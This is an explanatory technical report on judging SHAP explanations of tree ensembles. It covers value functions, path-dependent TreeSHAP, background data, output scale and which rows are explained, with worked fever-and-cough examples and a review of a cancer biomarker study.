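# Evaluating SHAP explanations of tree ensembles for stability, consistency and accuracy

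## SHAP values and the four signs used to judge them

SHAP values (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) are numbers that divide one prediction of a machine learning model among the model's inputs, or features. Suppose a model puts one patient's risk at 80 when its average prediction is 20. The SHAP values of that patient's temperature, age and blood tests then add up to the difference of 60, and each value is one feature's share. Researchers often compute SHAP values for random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which predict well from tables of data but are too large for a person to read. Real data don't include correct explanations to compare the SHAP values against, so many studies look for signs of quality instead. Four common signs are that the SHAP values spread widely, follow the feature values, agree with expert knowledge, and rank the features clearly.

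### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. Each question is about one feature (a column of the data table), such as "is the temperature above 38 degrees?", and each path ends at a leaf, which holds a prediction. A training algorithm builds the tree from past cases, picking at each point the question that best separates the outcomes. Small trees are easy to read, but they tend to predict poorly, and a slightly different set of past cases can produce quite a different tree.

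Tree ensembles get round this by combining many trees. A random forest trains each tree separately on a random resample of the rows and averages their outputs. Gradient boosting trains the trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and sums their outputs. XGBoost and CatBoost are widely used gradient boosting programs.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) described tree models as the most popular non-linear models in use. On its three medical datasets, gradient-boosted trees predicted better than linear models and neural networks. Neural networks pretrained on very large numbers of tables now lead benchmarks for tabular data, but boosted trees remain a standard choice. For example, *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) includes CatBoost among its reference models because it performs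 very well without tuning.

Tree ensembles are hard to interpret. One model in *Explainable AI for Trees* predicts death over twenty years of follow-up using 6,765 trees, each up to four questions deep. Readers can follow a patient's path through one of these trees, but they would learn little from following all 6,765 paths. The usual remedy is post-hoc explanation, which explains a model after training instead of making it readable by design. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 papers on how to evaluate explanations, classifies SHAP as a feature attribution, a type of explanation that gives one number for each input feature.

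### The Shapley formula on a tree with two symptoms

SHAP uses a method from cooperative game theory. In the early 1950s, Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Each member's share is the amount earnings rise when that member joins, averaged over all the orders in which the team could have assembled. In SHAP, the features used in a prediction are the team members, and a feature joins when its value becomes known.

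Write M for the number of features, N for the full set of them, x for the row of data to be explained, and f<sub>x</sub>(S) for the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The SHAP value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr)$$

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i. The difference on the right is the change in expected output when i is added to S, and the fraction is the proportion of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

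*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) includes a tree small enough to check by hand. It outputs 80 when a patient has both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. If each symptom occurs in half of all patients, independently of the other, each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the population. The prediction to explain is the 80 for a patient who has both symptoms.

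With nothing known, the expected output is a quarter of 80, or 20. With only the fever known it is 40, because half of the feverish patients also cough. With only the cough known it is 40 again, and with both known it is 80. When there are two features, both weights in the formula equal one half, so

$$\phi_{\text{fever}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(40-20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(80-40) = 10 + 20 = 30$$

The calculation for cough is the same, so each symptom gets 30. Together they make 60, which is the prediction of 80 minus the average of 20. The SHAP values for a row always sum to the prediction for that row minus the average prediction, a property called local accuracy.

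The same steps give SHAP values for the other three kinds of patient. For someone with a fever and no cough, the model predicts 0. If the fever becomes known first, the expected output rises from 20 to 40, then falls to 0 when the absence of cough becomes known. If the absence of cough becomes known first, the expected output drops from 20 to 0, and the fever then adds nothing. The averages over the two orders are 10 for the fever and −30 for the missing cough.

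| Patient | Prediction | SHAP value of fever | SHAP value of cough | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 80 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fever only | 0 | 10 | −30 | −20 |
| Cough only | 0 | −30 | 10 | −20 |
| Neither | 0 | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Local accuracy alone does not determine how to split the 60 points, since a division into 60 and 0 would also satisfy it. Ando Saabas proposed an older shortcut for trees that considers only the order in which the tree tests the features. If the tree tests fever first, that method gives fever 20 and cough 40, although the two symptoms play the same part in the rule. Shapley's averaging removes this dependence on order. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg and colleagues restate the underlying theorem that only Shapley's division satisfies all three of local accuracy, missingness (a feature that never changes the expected output gets zero) and the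 consistency axiom (a feature's credit must not fall when the model comes to depend on it more).

In the 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues also showed the fever-and-cough tree to 34 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, told them that a patient's risk had risen from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60-point increase between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. This is modest support because the study tested one symmetrical rule with two features, while the models researchers want to explain can have hundreds.

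The formula is also impractical to compute directly for large models, since 100 features give 2<sup>100</sup> possible sets S, or roughly 10<sup>30</sup>. TreeSHAP, the algorithm of the 2018 paper, avoids going through them one by one. Its basic step finds the expected output for a single set S by walking down the tree from the top. At a question about a known feature, the walk follows the branch that matches the patient's value. At a question about an absent feature, it takes both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the number of training rows that went that way. With fever known and cough absent, the leaves 80 and 0 get equal weight, which gives the 40 used above.

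To avoid repeating the walk for every set, TreeSHAP sends all of the sets down the tree together. At each branch it records the proportion of sets of each size that would pass through, because the Shapley weights depend on set size. At the leaves it converts these proportions into credit for the features along the path. An ensemble needs little extra work because the SHAP values of a sum of trees are the sums of the individual trees' SHAP values. The running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every added feature. Lundberg and colleagues report 0.08 seconds for an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features. The calculation is exact, so repeating it for the same model and patient gives the same numbers. A second version of TreeSHAP fills in absent features from a set of background data instead of the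 training counts, and can give different answers.

### Global importance and the beeswarm plot

A SHAP value belongs to one feature in one row. To describe the model as a whole, most studies calculate each feature's global importance by averaging the absolute values of its SHAP values over many rows. In the four-patient table, fever has a global importance of (30 + 10 + 30 + 10) / 4 = 20, and so has cough. The absolute values are essential here because fever's positive and negative SHAP values would otherwise average to zero, as if the symptom did not matter.

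A beeswarm plot shows the values behind that average. Each feature has a horizontal line, with the most globally important features at the top. Each row of data adds one dot to every line. The dot's horizontal position gives the SHAP value, and its colour gives the feature's own value, usually from blue for low to red for high. Dots at the same position pile up, so the line is thicker where there are more rows. For 400 patients spread evenly over the four combinations, the fever line would show four piles of 100 dots, with blue piles at −30 and −10 and red piles at 10 and 30. Having a fever always pushes the prediction up in this tree, by an amount that depends on whether the patient also has a cough.

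On real data, the points spread out instead of forming distinct piles. The 2018 paper plots SHAP values for a model of mortality among 9,932 people. The colour for age changes smoothly from left to right because SHAP values rise with age. Systolic blood pressure has a large effect only for a minority with high readings, whose points form a long tail on the right.

The default feature order can hide tails like that. SHAP's *beeswarm plot* documentation explains that this order places more emphasis on broad average effects and less on rare but large ones, and that the default plot shows at most ten features. A feature that decides the prediction for one patient in a hundred may therefore not appear at all. The software can also sort features by their largest absolute SHAP value, which brings such features to the top.

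### The four signs in a cancer study

This report uses the following names for the four common signs. Spread is how much a feature's SHAP values vary across rows for one fixed model. Directional consistency means that a feature's SHAP values either rise or fall throughout as the feature's value increases. Domain agreement is how well an explanation matches what experts believe about the subject. Ranking clarity is how far apart the features are in global importance, relative to the uncertainty of that importance.

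All four signs appear in some form in *Interpretable Multi-Cancer Early Detection* (Hajjar, Aldabbagh and Albaradei, 2025). Blood platelets take up RNA from tumours, so a blood sample may carry traces of a cancer elsewhere in the body. The study used 2,018 platelet RNA samples, 1,628 from patients with 18 types of cancer and 390 from people without symptoms, with at most 300 genes as features. It trained seven classifiers to detect cancer: two neural networks (one shallow, one deeper), XGBoost, a support vector machine, a random forest, logistic regression and a single decision tree. On 405 held-out samples, six of the seven performed similarly, with AUCs (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) from 0.905 for logistic regression to 0.928 for the shallow network. XGBoost scored 0.916, the random forest 0.909 and the single tree, the weakest of the seven, 0.787.

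To compare the explanations, Hajjar and colleagues drew a beeswarm plot for each classifier and judged it by eye on three criteria. Dispersion was the overall spread of SHAP values across samples. Colour gradient clarity was whether SHAP values rose or fell steadily with the gene's activity. Robustness was how evenly a feature's importance was distributed across samples, without gaps. This use of "robustness" is unusual because the word tends to mean resistance to some change, and a beeswarm plot does not show how SHAP values respond to a change.

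XGBoost had the widest spread of the seven models, but its colour gradient was only moderate and somewhat noisy. XGBoost and the random forest were both judged moderately consistent. The single tree did badly, with most of its SHAP values close to zero. Logistic regression had the cleanest gradient, and the neural networks were rated best overall for their balance of spread, consistency and interpretability.

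Some of these results follow from the type of model, regardless of how good the explanation is. Logistic regression adds up terms each proportional to one gene's activity, so SHAP values computed on that sum always form a smooth gradient. A single tree has few leaves and uses few genes, so its SHAP values can take only a limited number of positions, as in the four piles of the fever example, and any gene the tree doesn't use gets exactly zero. Gaps and a heap of dots at zero therefore represent the model correctly.

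Before plotting, Hajjar and colleagues also filtered the SHAP values used for the global interpretation, with the stated aim of limiting the influence of spurious extremes. For each gene, they set to zero any value outside bounds calculated from the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the values. They tuned the bounds so that the filter caught between 5% and 10% of the values, and where no setting achieved this, they clipped the extremes at fixed percentiles instead. The plots for individual patients used the original values. With exact TreeSHAP, however, an extreme value is the credit that the formula assigns to that gene for that patient rather than a calculation error, and the patient may simply be unusual.

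Filtering outliers can greatly change a gene's global importance. If the gene's SHAP value is −1 for 47 of 100 patients, 1 for another 47, and 20 for the remaining six, its global importance is (47 + 47 + 120) / 100 = 2.14. The middle half of the values runs from −1 to 1, so a filter with ordinary settings treats the six values of 20 as outliers and replaces them with zeros. Global importance falls to 0.94, the spread shrinks sharply, and the SHAP values for those six patients no longer sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. The filter is most likely to remove the rare, large effects that a beeswarm plot displays well. Hajjar and colleagues suggest that the single tree's values may be bunched because of heavy filtering or because the tree resolves gene importance poorly, but the plot can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

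The support vector machine's SHAP values were so slow to compute that the study explained only 50 test samples for it. Its weak results on spread and consistency therefore rest on far fewer plotted points than the other models' do.

The study compared the models' gene rankings by impression and also calculated the Spearman correlation for each pair of models. This correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well two rankings agree. XGBoost and the random forest agreed moderately (0.56). The shallow network agreed more closely with logistic regression (0.76) than with the deeper network (0.69), and the single tree's ranking was almost unrelated to the deeper network's (−0.06). Each comparison covered only genes with non-zero SHAP values in both models, so a gene that one model used and the other ignored did not lower the correlation.

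A good score is hard to define. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that different model architectures may learn distinct but equally valid rationales, so faithful explanations of those models should differ. For example, all seven classifiers in the cancer study predicted cancer for one patient's sample, but the top-ranked genes varied across their explanations. A correlation of 0.56 between XGBoost and the random forest also does not show whether either model's ranking would be stable if the model were retrained.

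Hajjar and colleagues then merged the rankings into a consensus, leaving out the single tree because its SHAP behaviour was inconsistent and weighting each remaining model by its AUC. The AUCs ranged only from 0.905 to 0.928, so the weights were nearly equal and did little to favour the better models. Their only remark on ranking clarity, in the discussion, is that the tree ensembles gave smoother global rankings, though often less sharply defined than those of the neural networks. They report no uncertainty for any gene's importance, so readers cannot tell whether the fifth gene really ranks above the sixth. A separate set of 255 samples offers some reassurance, as 9 of the top 15 genes were the same.

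The last sign was agreement with domain knowledge. The study compared its top genes with the cancer literature and found that many were already linked to cancer. SLC38A2, the most consistently ranked gene, encodes a transporter of glutamine, which tumour metabolism depends on, and IFITM3 has known roles in metastasis and in evading the immune system. Three other highly ranked genes, USF3, CLINT1 and ZNF542, had little or no established link to cancer. Hajjar and colleagues treated these three as leads for new discoveries and said they need laboratory work. This is a reasonable way to look for biomarkers but a weak test of the explanation, because no gene on the list could have counted against it: known genes were taken as support and unknown ones as possible discoveries.

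### Three words with several meanings

Such a study is hard to judge partly because terms vary. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that one work may use "robustness" and another "stability" for the same property, and that the formulas also differ.

Stability is measured by comparing explanations, but studies differ in what they vary. The chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* varies the input and expects similar cases to get similar explanations from the same model. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reruns the explainer on the same model and input and checks whether it ranks the features alike each time. Exact TreeSHAP always passes this second test, but its rankings may change when the model is retrained. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) examined stability under retraining with 100 models of credit card default, and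 *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) did so with models trained from different random seeds.

Consistency has at least two meanings in clinical papers alone. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* lists "accuracy, missingness, and consistency" as properties of SHAP values, referring to the formal axioms. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* instead measures consistency over 100 random resamples of the training data. A feature passes if it ranks in the top ten in at least 90% of the resamples, its importance varies by less than 30%, and its direction of effect holds in at least 85%. *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery* likewise refers to feature consistency and tracks ranks over 50 rounds of cross-validation.

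Outside medicine, *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) uses "consistency" only to mean that identical inputs get identical explanations. *Shapley in Context* (2026) uses it for rankings that barely change under small disturbances, which others would call stability. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* uses it for agreement between the explanations of different models with similar predictions, but adds that such agreement is undesirable if the models rely on different features.

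Accuracy can refer to the model's predictions, to the explanation, or to local accuracy, which requires the SHAP values and the baseline to add up to the model's output. The fever-and-cough tree satisfies local accuracy exactly even if its predictions are medically worthless, because the calculation doesn't use the patient's actual health. Agreement with expert opinion also doesn't show that an explanation is true to the model. Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish fidelity, which is how well an explanation reflects how the model actually produces its output, from plausibility, which is how well it fits human expectations.

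| Word | Meaning | Source of the usage | Less ambiguous name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Similar inputs to one model get similar explanations | *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* | Stability under input changes |
| Stability | Repeated runs of the explainer give the same ranking | *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* | Stability under recomputation |
| Stability | Newly trained models give the same ranking | *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*; *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* | Stability under retraining |
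| Consistency | A feature's credit does not fall when the model comes to depend on it more | Lundberg and colleagues; *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* | Consistency axiom |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* | Stability under recomputation |
| Consistency | Small disturbances barely move the feature ranks | *Shapley in Context* | Stability under input changes |
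| Consistency | Features keep their rank when the training data change | *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*; *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery* | Stability under resampling |
| Consistency | Different models with similar predictions get similar explanations | *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* | Agreement between models |
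| Consistency | SHAP values rise, or fall, with the feature value throughout | Hajjar and colleagues, as colour gradient clarity | Directional consistency |
| Accuracy | The model's predictions match real outcomes | Hajjar and colleagues | Predictive accuracy |
| Accuracy | SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the average prediction | Lundberg and colleagues | Local accuracy |
| Accuracy | The explanation, used as a predictor, does well on unseen data | *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* | Predictive accuracy of the explanation |
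| Accuracy | The explanation matches what the model computes | Dembinsky and colleagues, as fidelity | Faithfulness |
| Accuracy | The explanation matches what experts believe | Dembinsky and colleagues, as plausibility | Domain agreement |

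## Fixing what is explained before judging it

The fever-and-cough tree gave each patient one clear pair of SHAP values because the two symptoms occurred independently. Real features are usually correlated, and then one model can have several different sets of SHAP values. The values depend on four settings: how the calculation treats absent features, which background data it uses, which scale the model's output is on, and which rows the analyst explains. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among features, calls a Shapley value reported without its treatment of absent features "an underdetermined quantity". Each setting can change the spread or ranking of the SHAP values while the model stays the same, so an evaluator has to fix all four before applying any of the four signs.

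### Three ways to treat an absent feature

The value function defines f<sub>x</sub>(S) in the Shapley formula, which is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. Three value functions are common for trees.

The marginal value function keeps the known features at the patient's values and draws all the others from background data, ignoring any link between the two groups:

$$f_x(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

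Here x<sub>S</sub> holds the known values, and X<sub>S̄</sub> holds random values of the remaining features. Researchers also call this function interventional, and interventional TreeSHAP estimates it.

The conditional value function, also called observational, averages only over cases that share the known values:

$$f_x(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Path-dependent TreeSHAP instead uses the tree walk from the previous section, which takes its branch weights from the training counts.

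Marginal and conditional values differ when the symptoms are correlated. Suppose 40% of patients have both fever and cough, 40% have neither, and 10% have each symptom alone. Half of all patients then have a fever, but 80% of those who cough do. A model that predicts 80 for anyone with a fever and 0 for everyone else, without using the cough, has an average prediction of 40.

For a patient with both symptoms, knowing only about the cough leaves the expected output at 40 under the marginal rule, so fever gets all 40 points of credit and cough gets 0. Under the conditional rule, knowing about the cough raises the expected output to 64, because most patients with a cough also have a fever. Cough then gets ½(64 − 40) + ½(80 − 80) = 12 points, and fever gets the other 28.

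### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether the cough should get those 12 points. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that it should not. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output. An experimenter would find the effect of one input by setting it by hand and letting the others vary as they usually do, and the marginal value function gives the model's average output in that experiment. The conditional rule mixes the effects of the cough and the fever, because observing a cough also changes what one expects about the fever. The argument requires no knowledge of what causes what in patients, because it concerns only how the model turns inputs into outputs. The original SHAP paper defined SHAP values with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation.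 Janzing and colleagues regard the approximation as the right quantity and attempts to improve on it as a mistake.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in a real dataset. Their linear model, trained on records of 442 diabetes patients, used only three of the ten features, yet conditional Shapley values gave credit to the other seven. An auditor checking that a model ignores a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude from these values that the model uses it.

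Conditional values are also hard to estimate. If each of a patient's measurements is unique in the data, conditioning on any one of them leaves that patient as the only matching row. The first feature in any ordering then gets all the credit, so averaging over orderings gives every feature the same share, whatever the model does. Pooling similar patients avoids this, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the result depends on how similar the patients have to be. More generally, they point out that Shapley's uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has chosen a value function.

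Supporters of conditional values object to the artificial rows that the marginal rule creates. Combining one patient's known features with another's remaining features can produce a pregnant 80-year-old. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for conditional values, argues that a model's output for such combinations has little practical relevance and that marginal values can mislead when features are strongly dependent. *InstaSHAP* (2025) similarly finds that marginal methods overemphasise the model's algebra relative to the statistical structure of the data.

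Artificial rows can also hide discrimination. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates on realistic rows but not on unrealistic ones. The explanation methods LIME and KernelSHAP query the model on unrealistic rows, so their explanations do not reveal the discrimination. Interventional TreeSHAP also builds unrealistic rows.

Credit for a feature the model doesn't use can be useful. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model of five-year mortality on data from 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Conditional SHAP values still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with features in the model, such as waist circumference. If the omitted feature were a protected one, that credit would be a sign that the model may be using stand-ins for it, although they concede that an ordinary correlation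 analysis could reveal this too.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the question, and they support each side with an experiment. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and reset up to ten features to their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking used marginal values. But this test favours marginal values almost by construction. In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is reset.

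The other experiment used gene activity in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 true genes than marginal values did, because they spread credit to the correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. But marginal values did about as well when the model was an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the main step in computing the conditional values took six hours. Both experiments used linear models, so they give only indirect guidance for tree ensembles.

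The literature has not settled on which version to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional TreeSHAP as the default for tabular data. The marginal version is better for checking whether an explanation matches the model, since credit for a feature the model does not use would count as an error. Conditional values suit research into which measurements carry information about a disease, but the researcher also has to check the estimated conditional distribution, because any error in it passes into the SHAP values.

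### Two trees with identical predictions

Another problem with path-dependent TreeSHAP is that its values can depend on the order in which a tree tests its features. Consider two trees that both implement the original rule, which outputs 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. One tests fever first and then, for feverish patients only, cough. The other tests cough first and then fever. The two trees make the same prediction for every patient. In the correlated population, the average prediction is 32, so for a patient with both symptoms there are 48 points to divide between fever and cough.

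In the fever-first tree, suppose only the fever is known. The walk takes the fever branch, where 80% of the training patients also cough, and arrives at 64. Now suppose only the cough is known. At the fever question the walk gives each branch a weight of one half, because half of all training patients had a fever, and arrives at 40. It doesn't take into account that 80% of coughing patients are feverish. The credit for fever is therefore

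$$\phi_{\text{fever}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(64-32) + \tfrac{1}{2}(80-40) = 16 + 20 = 36$$

and cough gets the remaining 12. In the cough-first tree the two numbers trade places.

| Calculation | Expected output, only fever known | Expected output, only cough known | SHAP value of fever | SHAP value of cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, fever-first tree | 64 | 40 | 36 | 12 |
| Path-dependent, cough-first tree | 40 | 64 | 12 | 36 |
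| Interventional, either tree | 40 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Conditional, either tree | 64 | 64 | 24 | 24 |

The path-dependent version thus takes a conditional expectation for the symptom at the top of the tree and a marginal one for the symptom below it. Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, call this the path dependency issue. They trace it to the assumption that the feature tested at each question is independent of the known features, and propose training a small model at each question to estimate the branch weights properly. This mix of expectations is easy to miss, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), for instance, describes TreeSHAP as offering both the conditional and the interventional variants.

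Filom and colleagues, in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023), prove that for any single tree, both marginal and path-dependent SHAP values are constant within each cell of the grid formed by the tree's thresholds. The marginal values are weighted sums of the cells' probabilities, while the path-dependent values can contain ratios of the training proportions at the leaves, like the 40/50 behind the 64 above. More training data makes those proportions more precise, but the path-dependent values still do not converge to either the marginal or the conditional values. Path-dependent and marginal values agree when the features are independent, which is why the example in the previous section did not reveal the problem.

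Their own example has two features and a model that outputs 2.03 when X<sub>2</sub> is negative. When X<sub>2</sub> is positive, the output is 1 if X<sub>1</sub> is negative and 2 if X<sub>1</sub> is positive. As before, one tree tests X<sub>2</sub> first and the other tests X<sub>1</sub> first. The average output is 1.740, so for the rows with an output of 1, which make up 27% of the data, the two features' values must sum to −0.740. For the tree that starts with X<sub>2</sub>, the formula gives −0.490 to X<sub>1</sub> and −0.250 to X<sub>2</sub>. For the tree that starts with X<sub>1</sub>, it gives −0.287 to X<sub>1</sub> and −0.453 to X<sub>2</sub>, which reverses their order. The marginal values are −0.395 for X<sub>1</sub> and −0.345 for X<sub>2</sub> with both trees.

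Filom and colleagues chose the proportions so that both opening questions separate the data almost equally well, so a training algorithm could plausibly produce either tree. Retraining could therefore reverse a path-dependent ranking without changing any predictions, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model is unstable.

Averaging over many trees can reduce the effect but may not remove it. If half the trees in a forest start with fever and half with cough, each symptom gets 24. If 70% start with fever, fever gets 28.8 and cough gets 19.2.

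Users often get whichever version their software selects by default, and the defaults have changed. In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues described the path-dependent version as the default. Older SHAP documentation lists "interventional" as the default, and the current documentation lists "auto", which selects the interventional version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. Passing only the model therefore gives path-dependent values. shapiq, another Python library for Shapley values, also defaults to the path-dependent version.

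### Background data as the point of comparison

Interventional TreeSHAP explains the difference between a prediction and the average prediction over the background data, so changing the background changes what is explained. For the patient with both symptoms, a background of all patients gives 24 points to each symptom. If the background contains only patients with neither symptom, the average prediction falls to 0 and each symptom gets 40. If it contains only feverish patients, the average is 64, fever gets 0 and cough gets 16, because having a fever does not set this patient apart from the others. Each result is correct for its background. Sarpong and Commey argue that this dependence on the background is a failure only when researchers do not state their background or when they present the result as the only possible one.

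Using more background rows also makes the estimate more accurate, but slower to compute. Its mean squared error is typically inversely proportional to the number of rows, and the running time is proportional to it. Filom and colleagues cite a recommendation of 100 to 1,000 rows from the TreeSHAP documentation and note that experiments in the original paper used 200. Different random samples of background rows give somewhat different SHAP values. For CatBoost, whose trees apply the same split at every node on a given level, Filom and colleagues derive a method that precomputes the values for every leaf. It uses proportions from the whole training set that are already stored in the trees, so it needs no separate background sample.

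### Log-odds and probability

A classifier can express risk as a probability p or as log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.5 is 0 in log-odds, 0.99 is 4.6 and 0.999 is 6.9. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point of probability but 2.3 in log-odds. The same 2.3 increase would raise a patient's probability from 0.5 to 0.91.

Feature rankings can therefore depend on the scale. Suppose a blood test raises one patient's risk from 0.99 to 0.999, and age raises another's from 0.5 to 0.7. The blood test has the larger effect in log-odds (2.3 against 0.85) but the smaller one in probability (0.009 against 0.2). Log-odds suit questions about extreme risks, where the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 matters. Probabilities are closer to what a doctor or patient would notice.

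The average prediction also depends on the scale. For two patients with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99, the mean probability is 0.745, but the mean log-odds of 2.3 converts to 0.91. SHAP values calculated in log-odds can't be converted to probabilities one by one, because the converted values no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. The analyst therefore has to choose the scale before calculating them.

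By default, TreeExplainer, SHAP's tool for trees, explains a model's "raw" output, the quantity its trees jointly produce. XGBoost classifiers for yes-or-no outcomes add up log-odds, whereas random forests in the scikit-learn library average class proportions, which are probabilities. According to its documentation, shapiq likewise averages the trees in scikit-learn ensembles but uses raw scores from XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers. At default settings, SHAP values for an XGBoost model and a random forest are therefore in different units, so comparing their spread is meaningless. The output scale also limits which version of TreeSHAP can be used. According to the documentation for Alibi, a Python library of explanation methods, the path-dependent version should be used only with raw output, so explaining a boosted model's probabilities requires the interventional version.

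### Training rows and held-out rows

Global importance averages absolute SHAP values over rows, so it depends on which rows the analyst includes. In the correlated population, interventional TreeSHAP gives fever and cough the same global importance across all patients. Suppose a clinic explains only its feverish patients but keeps the full population as background. Four in five of these patients also cough and have a SHAP value of 24 for each symptom. The rest have 4 for fever and −36 for the missing cough. Fever's global importance is then 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 4 = 20, and cough's is 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 36 = 26.4. Cough now ranks first, although the model and the background are unchanged.

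Using training rows to compute SHAP values causes a subtler problem. Each tree in a random forest is trained on a resample of the rows. The rows in that resample are the tree's in-bag rows, and the third or so left out are its out-of-bag rows. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, points out that including in-bag rows biases SHAP values and suggests a correction. The older importance score built into most random forest software also uses in-bag rows, which can likewise make irrelevant features look important.

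For example, four patients have record numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40, and their outcomes happen to be 1, 0, 1 and 0. If no other feature predicts the outcome better, a deep tree can separate all four by record number. The average prediction is 0.5, so the record number gets a SHAP value of 0.5 or −0.5 for every patient, always in the direction of the true outcome. For new patients, it also gets 0.5 or −0.5, but the direction is right no more often than chance.

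Using held-out rows would not lower the record number's global importance in this single tree, because averaging absolute values discards the direction of each contribution. Held-out rows help more in a forest. Trees trained on a patient tend to move the prediction toward that patient's outcome, using noise features where necessary. For a new patient, the contributions of noise features agree less across trees and partly cancel. The single tree's explanation is still true to the model, which does use the record number, but the record number's global importance is not evidence that it helps predict new patients' outcomes.

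*A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) found in simulations that SHAP's tendency to favour irrelevant features grew with tree depth, and suggested using out-of-bag rows for SHAP as well. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes a later correction, SHAP-Shrunk, which splits the data and shrinks each feature's SHAP values according to how well the in-sample values agree with the out-of-sample ones. In the four-patient case, the record number's SHAP values would shrink towards zero because the two sets of values would not agree. The 2026 paper proposes an alternative that needs no extra split. It calculates a range for each SHAP value and uses the smallest magnitude in that range. In tests on 2,000 simulated rows with 50 independent features, this lowered the importance of irrelevant features with many distinct values.

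SHAP will rank features even when a model has learned nothing useful. In *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer*, Akaydın Gültürk and Genç (2026) refitted tree models on all available patients before explaining them, so no patients were held out for the explanations. The performance of the model based on inflammatory blood markers could not be distinguished from chance, yet its SHAP values still ranked the eosinophil-to-lymphocyte ratio highest. They warned readers not to treat that ranking as evidence of biological relevance. A sound approach is to check predictive performance on held-out rows, then calculate global importance on those same rows. Repeating the calculation on the training rows takes little extra work, and the model may have overfitted a feature that looks much more important there.

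### The settings to record

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report feature attributions and fill it in for an imaginary credit-risk model. They specify interventional TreeSHAP, a background of 1,000 training rows and the probability of default as the output. They also warn that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71. The entries below cover the four settings in this section.

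| Setting | What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of absent features | Value function, TreeSHAP version, software version, and any default left unchanged | Marginal; interventional TreeSHAP; shap 0.52.0 |
| Background data | Source, number of rows, method of selection and random seed | 1,000 training rows drawn at random, seed 7 |
| Output scale | Probability, log-odds or units of the outcome, and the class explained | Log-odds of high-grade cancer |
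| Rows explained | Training, out-of-bag or held-out; number of rows; any subgroup | All 400 held-out patients |

The software version belongs in the record because the same line of code has behaved differently in different releases. Akaydın Gültürk and Genç give the version, the explainer and the output scale in their methods section, which is more than many studies do, but not the background data or how they treated absent features.

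A study that compares models should use the same settings for all of them. For example, an evaluator comparing an XGBoost classifier with a random forest can use interventional TreeSHAP with probability output, the same background rows and the same held-out patients for both.

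## What the spread of SHAP values shows

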